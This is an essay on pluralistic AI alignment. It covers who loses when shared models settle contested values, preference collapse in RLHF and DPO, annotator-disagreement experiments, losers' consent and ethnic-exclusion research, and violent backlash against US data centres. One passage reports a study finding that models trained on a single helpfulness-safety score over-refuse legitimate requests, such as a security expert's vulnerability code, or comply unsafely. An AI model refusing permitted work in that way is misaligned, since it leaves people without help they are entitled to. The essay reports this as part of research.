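# How shared AI systems can keep the people they overrule engaged in society

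## How decisions in a shared AI system create winners and losers

A shared AI system is an AI model or service whose developer sets its behaviour once for groups that disagree. A familiar example is a general-purpose chatbot, where the same training shapes the answers given to a devout family and a secular one. Other shared systems are less visible, such as those that sort posts for a social network or flag cases for a public office. On most requests, sharing a system disadvantages nobody, because people broadly agree on what a good answer looks like. When they disagree, the developer has to choose, since one behaviour cannot match incompatible wishes.

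When a shared AI system chooses one option over another, the people who wanted the other option lose. They aren't necessarily to blame or badly harmed, since everybody who lives under common rules loses sometimes. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who try to design AI for people with conflicting values instead of for one average person, start from the people who lose. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. An AI system has many principals at once, including its developers, its users and people who never use it. LaCroix argues that even a system that pursues its goal perfectly and transparently can serve some of them at the expense of others. He therefore thinks people should ask whom a system is aligned for and what is lost as a result.

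### Where the contested choices enter

Many developers write down how their AI should behave in a document often called a constitution or a model specification. Wording the rules is often easier than deciding how to apply them. Almost anyone would agree that an AI should respect an adult's choices about her own life and protect users from serious harm. But if a woman asks for help with a religious fast that runs longer than doctors advise, some people want the model to help her do it as safely as possible, and others want it to talk her out of it. Both groups accept both rules but disagree about which comes first.

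In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey work on AI that uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences become one collective decision. They note that somebody has already combined principles to produce a constitution, and somebody must still use discretion when those principles conflict. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, arguing that fixing the principles in advance bypasses human disagreement. That seems too strong for a constitution whose drafters consulted widely, but the drafters do end up making the decision.

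Preference learning trains a model on people's judgements instead of rules. People called annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, or rate answers one by one, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. The contested choices are who the annotators are and where they draw the line. When Ali and colleagues showed men and women the same set of gender-related responses, the men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower than the women's. A borderline response can therefore pass when most annotators are men but fail when most are women.

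A model's defaults determine what users get when they don't ask for anything specific. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points to conflicts between family and career. For example, a young man whose parents expect him home might ask a model whether to take a job abroad. If the model's default favours individual autonomy, it will treat the decision as his alone. Users from a community with strong family obligations may feel that this answer skips the main question, which is what he owes his parents.

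He can at least override the default by explaining what he wants, but a user whose request is refused has less room to do so. Bao and colleagues describe a security expert who asks for code that analyses a vulnerability. She needs it for her work, but people whose systems she does not defend would rather the model did not give such code to strangers. They argue that a model trained on a single score combining helpfulness and safety will tend either to refuse too much or to comply unsafely. They wrote 91 difficult prompts and collected 364 responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the responses (27.2% with partial credit) recognised the conflict, disagreement or missing information in the prompt and handled it suitably, for instance by asking whether the user had authorisation. The researchers designed the prompts to expose this fault and do not offer the rates as a measure of ordinary use.

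An institution may also use the system to make a ruling. Suppose a platform uses a model for content moderation, and a member posts a passage of scripture that condemns homosexuality. Some readers see religious speech and think the platform should leave it up, while others see an attack on them and think the platform should take it down. Tactful wording can't satisfy both groups, because the post either stays up or comes down. The person who loses may never have opened an AI service. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where models learn from biased arrest records and the communities the models affect most have the least access to ways of correcting them.

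### What the losers can do

Political scientists have studied losers for far longer than AI researchers have, mostly after elections. In 1991, Adam Przeworski defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. His definition emphasizes the losers because an election settles something only if they accept the result and take part in the next one. Losers' consent is the willingness to accept a decision one has lost as legitimate and to keep taking part.

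The name comes from *Losers' Consent* (2005), a book by Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug. They used the European Values Study of 1999–2000 to compare voters in 18 old democracies and 15 post-Communist countries. According to the *Losers' Consent* page of PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that hosted the project, people who had voted for the losing side supported the political system less than winners on every measure, including belief in the core principles of democracy. The gap was wider in the newer democracies, where, in the researchers' words, losers had not yet learned to lose. Voters for Communist parties were an exception. They had lost an entire system that guaranteed them victory, yet they had at least as much confidence in parliament as other voters, perhaps because some of their parties could continue the fight there. The publisher's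 summary, on 49th Shelf's *Losers' Consent* listing, says losing usually makes voters ambivalent towards political authorities, which is milder than revolt. But PRIO also links how losers judge a system to political conflict and, in extreme cases, civil war.

All of this evidence comes from elections, and applying it to AI needs justification. A voter who loses knows that she lost, who won and roughly when she can try again. A chatbot user sees an answer but no announced result, and he may not realise that anyone made a decision. Not knowing could spare him resentment, but it could also make him more resentful when he finds out.

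In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of any organisation can leave, which he called exit, or speak up and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is easier from some AI systems than from others. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's defaults can simply switch to another, but someone whose post a platform's model removed can leave only by giving up their audience, and nobody can opt out of a police force's use of AI. Voice can also have little effect. If thumbs-down ratings feed the next round of preference learning, an overruled user who gives one adds a single judgement to a pool in which people like him are already outnumbered. A group is alienated when it loses its attachment to the common system and withdraws, refuses to comply or turns to open conflict.

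### How training enlarges a majority

How badly an outnumbered group does depends on some mathematics that few users ever see. Preference learning usually runs in two stages. Developers begin by fitting a reward model, a function that scores answers, so that its scores predict which of two answers annotators will pick. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the gap between the two scores:

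$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If annotators split evenly, the gap is zero. If 60% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

In the next stage the developers train the language model itself to earn high scores. They subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with, because a model that chases the score without restraint ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the best possible result of this trade-off. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its probability in the starting model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where β is the weight of the penalty. With two answers and a Bradley–Terry reward, that works out as

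$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{start}}(A)}{P_{\text{start}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{\text{share preferring } A}{\text{share preferring } B}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The result depends heavily on the exponent, which is one divided by the penalty weight. Rafailov and colleagues used a default weight of 0.1, which makes the exponent ten. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the odds in favour of A after training are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore gives A about 98% of the time and B less than 2% of the time, even though 40% of the annotators wanted B.

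The same formula gives the following shares for other majorities and other weights, always from an even-handed start.

| Annotators who prefer A | A's share of answers, weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for the two-stage procedure.) Without the penalty, the model gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning methods, restates this result as a theorem. If the penalty has a weight of exactly 1 and the model starts out favouring neither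 answer, the shares stay the same. The human judgements are identical in every column of the table, and only the weight, which an engineer sets, differs.

Halpern and colleagues argue that a slight majority preference can produce such a one-sided result because standard training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. It therefore cannot distinguish a population in which everyone finds the two answers nearly equal from one split between two camps with strong preferences. Always giving the slightly preferred answer is sensible in the first population, where it hurts nobody much, but in the second it means that two people in five never get the answer they want. One comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish these cases. Two can be enough under fairly mild conditions, according to work the survey reviews, so the problem comes partly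 from how little developers ask each annotator.

The 98% is a target, not a measurement of any chatbot in use. Real training runs stop before they reach the optimum, and real reward models are imperfect. Xiao and colleagues concede that the penalty weight can correct for an imperfect reward model, in which case its distorting effect may be small. The even-handed starting model is also a simplification. When they took pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model very often put nearly all its probability on one answer in the pair. This matters because the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the effect of the reward. If the starting model favours B nine to one, the 60% majority still wins at a weight of 0.1, with about 87% of answers, but loses at a weight of 1, with 14%.

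To avoid collapse, Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the optimal model reproduces the annotators' split. Their first version sometimes made the model produce gibberish, so they had to limit the new term to answers to which the starting model already gave a reasonably high probability. With that change, the distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. This may not help a minority much, because a model that gives answer B 40% of the time gives it to people at random, regardless of which answer they wanted.

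Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems reduce each set of judgements to a majority vote before training, so a 60–40 split appears in the data as unanimous. Training can then push the reward gap above 0.405, and even a penalty weight of 1 no longer protects the minority.

With more than two candidate answers, the majority's favourite does not always win. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no constraint on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, C, B and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If an answer gets one point for each answer ranked below it on a person's list, A averages 1.2 points, C 1.0 and B 0.8, so A wins. If we add D, a slightly worse paraphrase of C that everyone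 ranks just below C, A's average rises to 1.8 but C's rises to 2.0. C then wins, although 60% of people still prefer A to C.

The minority in this example does better than before, since C is at least its second choice, but only because of a paraphrase. Halpern and colleagues stress that language models produce near-copies of some answers far more than of others, for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences, so who loses can depend on how a developer happened to sample the candidates. They also note the old complaint that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

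### Losing once and losing every time

A single 60–40 split is a poor guide to a group's prospects, which depend on whether the same people are in the minority on later questions too.

Suppose ten issues each divide the population 60 to 40, and the majority wins every time. In one society, the same 40% disagrees with the majority on every issue and so loses all ten. This group is a persistent minority. In another society, the divisions are independent, so a person's position on one issue doesn't help predict her position on the next. She loses four issues on average. Her chance of losing all ten is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 10,000, and her chance of winning all ten is about 0.6%. Nearly everyone in this second society therefore loses several issues and wins others.

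Averages hide the difference between the two societies. With a population of a million, each produces four million individual defeats across the ten issues, and a survey of how often people got their way would average 60% in both. But about 400,000 people lost on all ten issues in the first society, compared with about a hundred in the second. Bao and colleagues make a similar complaint about the benchmarks developers use to compare models, where the mean score can stay high while responses that suit a majority repeatedly fail the same minority community.

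Even partial alignment between issues can do damage. Suppose a fifth of the population has an 80% chance of being on the losing side of each issue, and everyone else has a 30% chance. The average is still 40%, but people in the disadvantaged fifth lose eight issues out of ten on average, and roughly one in nine loses all ten.

Preference collapse makes the persistent minority's position worse. If a model answered in the same 60–40 split as the members, a minority member who asked it about all ten issues would almost certainly get her own side's answer at least once, and would get it four times on average. If the model instead gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, the chance that she never gets her side's answer is about 82%, so after losing all ten decisions she would probably also see no sign of her side's view in the model's answers.

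### An experiment on whose feedback counts

A study that Ali and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 provides evidence on how far real groups agree and how much it matters whose judgements go into training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Every prompt concerned gender, and the model that wrote the responses had no safety filtering, so some of the material was offensive. On average, about three people rated each response. They differed in 85% of cases, though that figure counts any difference on a five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree".

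Raters' backgrounds predicted some of the differences in their ratings. The extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (2025) reports that men saw less toxicity and stereotyping than women, with 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. These percentages compare odds, not the scores themselves. Which groups differed depended on the quality being rated. Gender mattered for toxicity and stereotyping, politics and ethnicity for sensitivity and emotional awareness, and age for helpfulness, though only in one age bracket. Raters within each group agreed only modestly about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In this data, the groups look more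 like the society whose losers change from issue to issue than the one with a permanent losing bloc. But five ratings of the same gender-related answers are a poor substitute for ten separate political issues, and they could easily miss a persistent minority.

The researchers then trained models on each group's ratings separately, using equal numbers of ratings per group, and did this with seven small open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50. Training on liberals' feedback instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score, which counts each response as 0 or 1, by 0.049. Training on White participants' feedback instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. Training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of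 these models differed significantly on the quality it was not trained on. The effects are small and in the direction the ratings would suggest, because feedback from a group that already finds the responses emotionally aware changes the model less.

Decisions that most people would call technical moved the models further. Ali and colleagues handled the disagreements in the full set of toxicity ratings in five ways.

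| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater's rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Moving from majority vote to keeping every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between using women's feedback and men's. The effect also varied with the rating scale. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, the training algorithm Direct Preference Optimization, developed by Rafailov and colleagues, reduced toxicity by 0.159. Another algorithm, GRPO, which scores several answers to a prompt against one another, reduced it by 0.020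 on the same data.

Some of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from having the most examples to train on, while requiring full agreement leaves the fewest. But the number of examples cannot explain the whole advantage. Averaging and majority vote both leave one rating per response, yet averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, while majority vote barely beat picking a rater at random. An average still reflects a dissenter's strong objection, which a majority vote discards.

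Ali and colleagues conclude that aggregation can shut out perspectives that matter for safety, and that inclusive methods make models safer. Their results support the second claim for toxicity, in small models given prompts about gender. The first is more of an inference, because they trained a separate model for each group and did not train one on mixed feedback to measure which group it ended up closest to. Conservatives made up only 19% of the sample. Some raters also wanted lower toxicity more than others did, and a participant who saw nothing wrong with a response loses when training suppresses it, even if the method kept his rating.

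## Whether alienated losers endanger everyone else

People who worry about persistent minorities often treat two claims as one. One is that a group is wronged when it must live by rules that almost never go its way. The other is that such a group will eventually stop cooperating or start fighting, and that people outside it will get hurt.

Whether an overruled group has been wronged is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A small, scattered religious community could lose every decision and never trouble anybody, and its complaint would be as good as an armed group's. A group that has always been in charge could turn violent the first time it has to share power, even though nobody has wronged it. A developer or government that cared only about the danger would make concessions to the groups most able to cause trouble and ignore the quiet ones. Still, if alienated losers do endanger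 everyone else, the majority has a selfish reason to care about the people it overrules. The claim that they do is also a prediction, so evidence can count for or against it.

### The steps from losing to fighting

For the prediction to come true, several things have to happen in turn, and at each point many people go no further.

Political scientists who study elections say that losing lowers people's opinion of the political system because it feels bad and leaves them with policies they didn't want. If the losses continue, some people begin to blame the contest itself. *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) compares them to sports fans who go off a whole sport because their team keeps losing. A voter who keeps losing may decide that the system is unfair partly to save face, though the system may in fact be unfair.

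Next she has to give up hope of winning later. This is probably the most important step, because someone who expects to win next year has a reason to put up with a loss.

A loser without hope can still react in several ways. *Sore losers on election night?* (Bäckström, 2025) lists effects that earlier researchers have linked to losers' dissatisfaction after elections, including less willingness to obey laws, more protest, boycotts, civil disobedience and rioting. With a shared AI system, the easiest reaction is to withdraw. A community that distrusts a chatbot can stop using it and stop rating its answers. But the community's judgements then disappear from the data developers use for preference learning, so it may lose by an even wider margin after the next round of training.

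The last step is harm to other people, which withdrawal doesn't always cause. A community that stops asking a chatbot for recipes harms nobody else, but one that stops trusting the system a health service uses to give vaccination advice may spread measles to its neighbours' children.

### A calculation of when losers stay

Przeworski also explained why the losers of elections usually comply. They weigh what they can expect from staying in the system, including the chance of winning later, against what they can expect from trying to overthrow it. The following calculation makes a similar comparison using hypothetical numbers.

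Suppose a group has just lost a decision. Each round that it wins is worth 1, each round that it loses is worth nothing, and it values every round at 0.9 times the one before. Let p be its chance of winning any later round. If it stays, it gets nothing now and can expect

$$0.9p + 0.81p + 0.729p + \dots = 9p$$

If it revolts, it pays a cost of 1. With probability 0.3 the revolt succeeds and the group wins every round from the present one onwards, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Otherwise the revolt fails and the group never wins again. Revolt is therefore worth

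$$0.3 \times 10 - 1 = 2$$

The group does better by staying only if its chance of winning each later round is at least 2/9, or about 22%.

Groups from the earlier examples fall on both sides of this line. When a population divides 60 to 40 on ten independent issues, each person wins about 60% of the time and has strong reason to stay. The persistent minority has no reason to stay because it never wins. The disadvantaged fifth wins two issues in ten, which is just below the line.

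The threshold moves a good deal when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Value of revolt | Value of staying | Chance of winning needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9p | 22% |
| Revolt succeeds half the time | 4 | 9p | 44% |
| Revolt succeeds one time in ten | 0 | 9p | none |
| Revolt costs 2 | 1 | 9p | 11% |
| The group values each round at 0.95 of the one before | 5 | 19p | 26% |
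| A win is worth 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5p | 11% |
| A win is worth 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.9p | none |

For AI, the most important factor may be how much a group values winning each decision. If it cares only a tenth as much, it would lose more than it gained by revolting, so it stays even if it can never win. The stakes are probably that low for most of what people ask a chatbot, but they may be higher for decisions about who receives a benefit, whose posts stay up or whom the police stop.

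A group may also get something even when it loses. If every defeat still leaves it with a fifth of what a win would have brought, staying is worth 0.2 × 10, or 2, even if the group never wins. Revolt is also worth 2, so the group does better by staying if it gets more than a fifth. A majority could therefore keep a persistent minority from revolting without ever letting it win, provided it leaves the minority enough.

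Weak groups may prefer to leave. Suppose that a revolt succeeds only one time in five, so revolting is worth 1, and that life outside the system is worth 0.15 in every later round, or 1.35 in total. The group then never revolts, but it leaves if its chance of winning within the system is below 15%.

The calculation treats a group as one person. In a real group, each member would rather others took the risk, so revolts should be rarer than it predicts. But a single angry person can shoot at a house without asking the rest of the group or working out whether it is worthwhile.

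### Ethnic groups without a share of power

The best evidence for the danger comes from ethnic groups that have no share in governing their country. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min built a dataset, Ethnic Power Relations, covering 733 groups in 155 countries from 1946 to 2005. Country experts rated how much access each group's representatives had to central government, from a monopoly of power to active discrimination. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), they found that the more completely a government excluded a group, the more likely the group was to start an armed conflict with it. The risk was also higher if the group had recently lost power, had fought before or was better able to mobilise.

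A related 2009 study of whole countries found that ethnic politics predicted civil war about as strongly as economic development did. That is a large effect, since poverty is one of the best-established predictors of civil war. The risk was higher in countries that excluded a large part of their population, but ethnic diversity alone did not raise it.

Although exclusion raised the risk of rebellion, rebellion was still rare. The researchers counted 110 ethnic conflicts in sixty years, so in any given year nearly all excluded groups stayed at peace.

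Governments may also exclude groups they already expect to rebel, in which case the risk of conflict would partly explain the exclusion. Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Cederman tried to address this problem in 2016 by comparing former British and French colonies. The two empires had ruled differently, and this affected which groups held power at independence. They still found that exclusion made conflict more likely.

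The finding about groups that recently lost power suggests that a sudden fall in status can be at least as dangerous as a long run of defeats. These groups differ from persistent minorities, which never had power to lose. Sharing power has risks too. The 2009 study found more violent infighting in countries where many ethnic elites shared the government.

Applying this research to AI is a large extrapolation, because exclusion from the state can affect a group's safety, land and livelihood all at once, whereas a group that dislikes a chatbot's answers loses far less.

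### Voters who lose elections

Research on elections seems more reassuring at first. Tomic and colleagues analyzed surveys from 35 elections in 30 democracies between 2016 and 2021. People who had voted for a winning party were 0.33 points more satisfied with democracy, on a five-point scale, than people who had voted for a losing one. Part of this gap arose because supporters of larger parties tend to be more satisfied anyway. Adjusting for party size reduced the gap to 0.19 points.

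Respondents also said how much they agreed that the majority should get its way at the expense of minority rights, and that a strong leader who bends the rules is good. Winners agreed slightly more than losers with both, but after the same adjustment the difference was only 0.06 points. Among those who most disliked rival parties, the gap in satisfaction grew to about half a point, mainly because the losers were less satisfied. The gap in support for democratic norms did not grow.

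Tomic and colleagues also studied two elections in which voters learned the outcome while a survey was under way. After New Zealand's 2017 election, the National Party expected to govern, but a smaller party chose to govern with Labour instead. National voters' satisfaction with democracy fell by 0.30 points on the five-point scale, while their support for democratic norms did not measurably change. Labour voters became more favourable to a leader who bends the rules. In Chile, Gabriel Boric's narrow victory in 2021 raised his voters' trust in the government by 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and neither side's support for democratic norms changed significantly.

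These results count against the idea that losing an election turns people against democracy, but they are weaker evidence that losers are harmless. Minority rights and limits on leaders protect the losing side, so a loser who was close to refusing to comply could answer questions about them the same way as a contented one. Those questions are better at detecting winners who would abuse their power, and the only clear change in New Zealand was among the winners. People who hadn't voted may tell us more about alienation. They were about as dissatisfied as the losers, but as willing as the winners to accept a rule-bending leader and to let the majority override minorities.

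Other political scientists tried to isolate the effect of learning that one has lost. They searched 389 surveys for elections after which voters knew how many votes each party had won but not which parties would govern. Only three were suitable: Norway in 1997, the Netherlands in 2012 and Iceland in 2017. The researchers compared people interviewed shortly before the news of the new government with people interviewed shortly after. Learning that they had lost had no detectable effect on losers' satisfaction with democracy, while winners unexpectedly became less satisfied. However, by its more cautious estimates, the study could reliably detect an effect on losers only if it was at least around half a standard deviation. The entire gap between winners and losers was smaller than that in Norway and the Netherlands, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

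Bäckström's work suggests another reason for the null result. He used 21 samples from the European Social Survey whose interviews happened to span the announcement of an election result. When the government changed hands, a new gap between winners and losers took a few weeks to appear, so comparing the days just before and after the announcement would miss most of it. He thinks voters gradually take their cues from politicians, the media and people they know, although he did not test that explanation directly. If he is right, users might come to resent a chatbot's default only after a preacher or politician told them about it.

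Losing voters became less satisfied between 1995 and 2024, according to Dawson (2026), *The development of the winner-loser gap*, which combined 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies. The gap in satisfaction between winners and losers grew from 5.5 to 10.3 percentage points. Winners' satisfaction stayed roughly level, while losers' fell until it was hard to distinguish from that of people who don't vote. More losers may therefore be close to withdrawing, but the surveys can't confirm this because they didn't follow the same people over time. They also can't show what happens to people who lose repeatedly.

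Dawson attributes about 27% of the growth (margin of error 15% to 47%) to the decline of democratic institutions within countries. Courts and civil liberties limit what a winner can do to a loser. When they weaken, a loser keeps less after each defeat, which made staying less attractive in the calculation above. He estimated 17% for political polarisation, but the margin of error ran from below zero to 57%, so polarisation may have contributed a lot or nothing. Countries also differed, with losers in Britain becoming much less satisfied while winners did not. In the United States both sides became less satisfied, and the gap shrank slightly.

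### Groups that cannot expect to win

All these voters live in countries where power can change hands, because Tomic and colleagues excluded countries where it can't. They offer two explanations for the small difference between winners and losers. Citizens may be more principled than people assume, or they may be shrewd and support limits on power because they know their own side will eventually lose. If they are shrewd, fair elections work as insurance, but only for people who believe their position could soon change. A persistent minority doesn't believe this, so it may have no reason to keep supporting the rules.

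The two bodies of research are therefore compatible. Voters with a fair chance of winning mostly put up with losing, and ethnic groups with no access to power sometimes rebel. The calculation would predict the same pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that hope of winning is the cause, because voters in established democracies and excluded ethnic groups also differ in wealth, access to weapons and how the state treats them. A better test would compare groups within one democracy, some that always lose and some that occasionally win, and would record what they do as well as what they tell interviewers. Experiments on whether people accept a single decision can't show whether hope is the cause either, because one loss leaves hope intact.

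Like the excluded groups, a group that a shared AI system overrules has no scheduled chance to win, because no regular election decides how a chatbot will behave. Preference collapse can also leave even a large minority with almost no chance of getting the answer it wants.

In most other respects the group is better off. It can usually leave, and people banned from one platform often move to another. It still votes, runs its own schools and places of worship, and wins some decisions there. Most decisions AI makes today also matter too little to fight over. Joel Leibo and co-authors fear that communities will resist an AI that imposes the same norms on everyone. Such resistance seems most likely where an AI system controls something people can't do without and other institutions defer to it. If the same few models came to decide on loans, school places, policing and public speech, a group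 that lost in one area would tend to lose in the others and would find it much harder to leave.

### The American fight over data centres

Many people in the United States already feel overruled by AI companies and the governments that support those companies. The dispute is about data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

Opposition to new data centres grew quickly in 2026. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 61% of adults opposed them in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten adults were opposed, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. The figure was lower for a narrower question. In Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026),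 half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January.

Some communities have good reason to feel overruled. The board of Saline Township in Michigan voted against rezoning farmland for a data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. After the developer sued, the township settled and let the project go ahead, Gizmodo reported. *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes the anger in Boulder City, Nevada, where the federal government approved a data centre on public land without giving residents a say. A 2025 West Virginia law reduces local governments' power over where data centres go, according to Fortune (2026).

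Most opponents have responded with what Hirschman called voice. Chang (2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*) reports over 300 local bans and moratoriums between 2023 and June 2026, the great majority in 2026. New York became the first state to pause the construction of very large data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Six days later, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium, one of several new steps that Greenwood (2026) lists in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

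It is less clear whether these victories change much, because most construction can continue even when opponents win nearly every vote. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the bans are holding up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring online in 2027. This figure probably understates the opponents' influence, since protests, lawsuits and zoning disputes can stop a project without a ban.

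A few people have turned to threats and violence. In April somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026). In Saline Township the treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned over death threats. The officials threatened there had first refused the project, then given in under legal pressure. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, says in the same article that attackers target such officials because company executives have guards. If so, the people who get hurt may not be the ones who made the decision.

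It is hard to say how much of this comes from losing. Police in Marshall, Michigan, told council members about a credible death threat shortly after the council passed the one-year moratorium that opponents wanted. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* notes that nobody knows which side the sender was on. Threats against local officials were also rising before data centres became a national issue. *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials* (Midthun and Spear, 2026) cites a 74% increase in threats and harassment between 2022 and 2024.

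Violent language is a small part of the opposition to data centres. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) tracked discussion of data centres on social media, mainly X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds of threatening posts, a small fraction of the total, and most of the direct threats were about sabotaging buildings, not attacking people. But a few threats can affect a whole town. Some councils have shut down public comment, which takes away a peaceful way to object from everyone who was using it.

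Fear of a few violent opponents can also lead the authorities to treat the rest as suspects. The Intercept (2026) obtained documents from police intelligence centres that assessed opposition to data centres as a possible threat. A Philadelphia police spokesperson said such assessments don't characterise lawful activity as criminal. Even so, residents who already think officials ignore them are unlikely to be reassured when they learn that police have assessed their opposition as a possible threat.

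The case supports part of the danger argument, because some people who felt overruled became violent and harmed bystanders. But opponents of data centres are a majority in most polls, win most of the votes, and come from both parties, so they are not a persistent minority. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed local data centres.

Opposition to data centres is even weaker evidence about the values that developers build into models, because people object mostly to the centres' effects on electricity bills, water and land. While opposition rose by 12 points in the Annenberg surveys, expectations of AI's effect on the country did not significantly change, and heavy users of AI were nearly as opposed as people who never used it. Companies can also address many of the complaints. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports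 that support for statewide moratoriums softens if companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. Companies would find it much harder to compensate parents who believe that a chatbot is turning their children away from their religion.

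## One set of rules that every group could accept

The simplest way for a shared AI system to avoid alienating people is to overrule fewer of them. If every group could accept the same rules, nobody would need compensation, a guaranteed share of decisions or a separate system.

People may disagree less about how an AI should behave than their politics suggests, so a set of rules that every group could accept could be more realistic than it sounds. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had about a thousand American adults vote on proposed rules for a chatbot. The typical proposal divided them about as much as an 88-to-12 vote would.

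People can also find common ground that they didn't know they had. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* how the country dealt with fake investment adverts that used famous people's faces. The public wanted action but not censorship. A representative sample of 447 citizens met in 44 online groups and considered ideas such as digital signatures for adverts and making platforms liable for victims' losses. The final package had more than 85% support across party lines, and amendments passed within months. Tang advocates this method, and the case was easier than most moral disputes because few people support scams. But a poll that offered only a choice between censorship and doing nothing would have missed the solution.

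A common rulebook also helps groups that are too small or weak to bargain for anything of their own, much as a bill of rights does. Groups that are overruled can at least read the rules, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the choices of hired annotators. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that published rules constrain the people who write them, because any change has to be explicit. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules, also leaves room for disagreement by combining a small set of rules that nobody can override with a larger set of defaults that users can change.

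The hard part is finding rules that every group accepts. Philosophers have mostly asked what people would agree on after reflection, while AI companies have asked members of the public what they want now.

### What people would agree on after reflection

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI far more powerful than any person would work out what humanity would want under better conditions. He didn't want the AI's programmers to impose their own morality on everyone else. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues quote his definition, which begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster".

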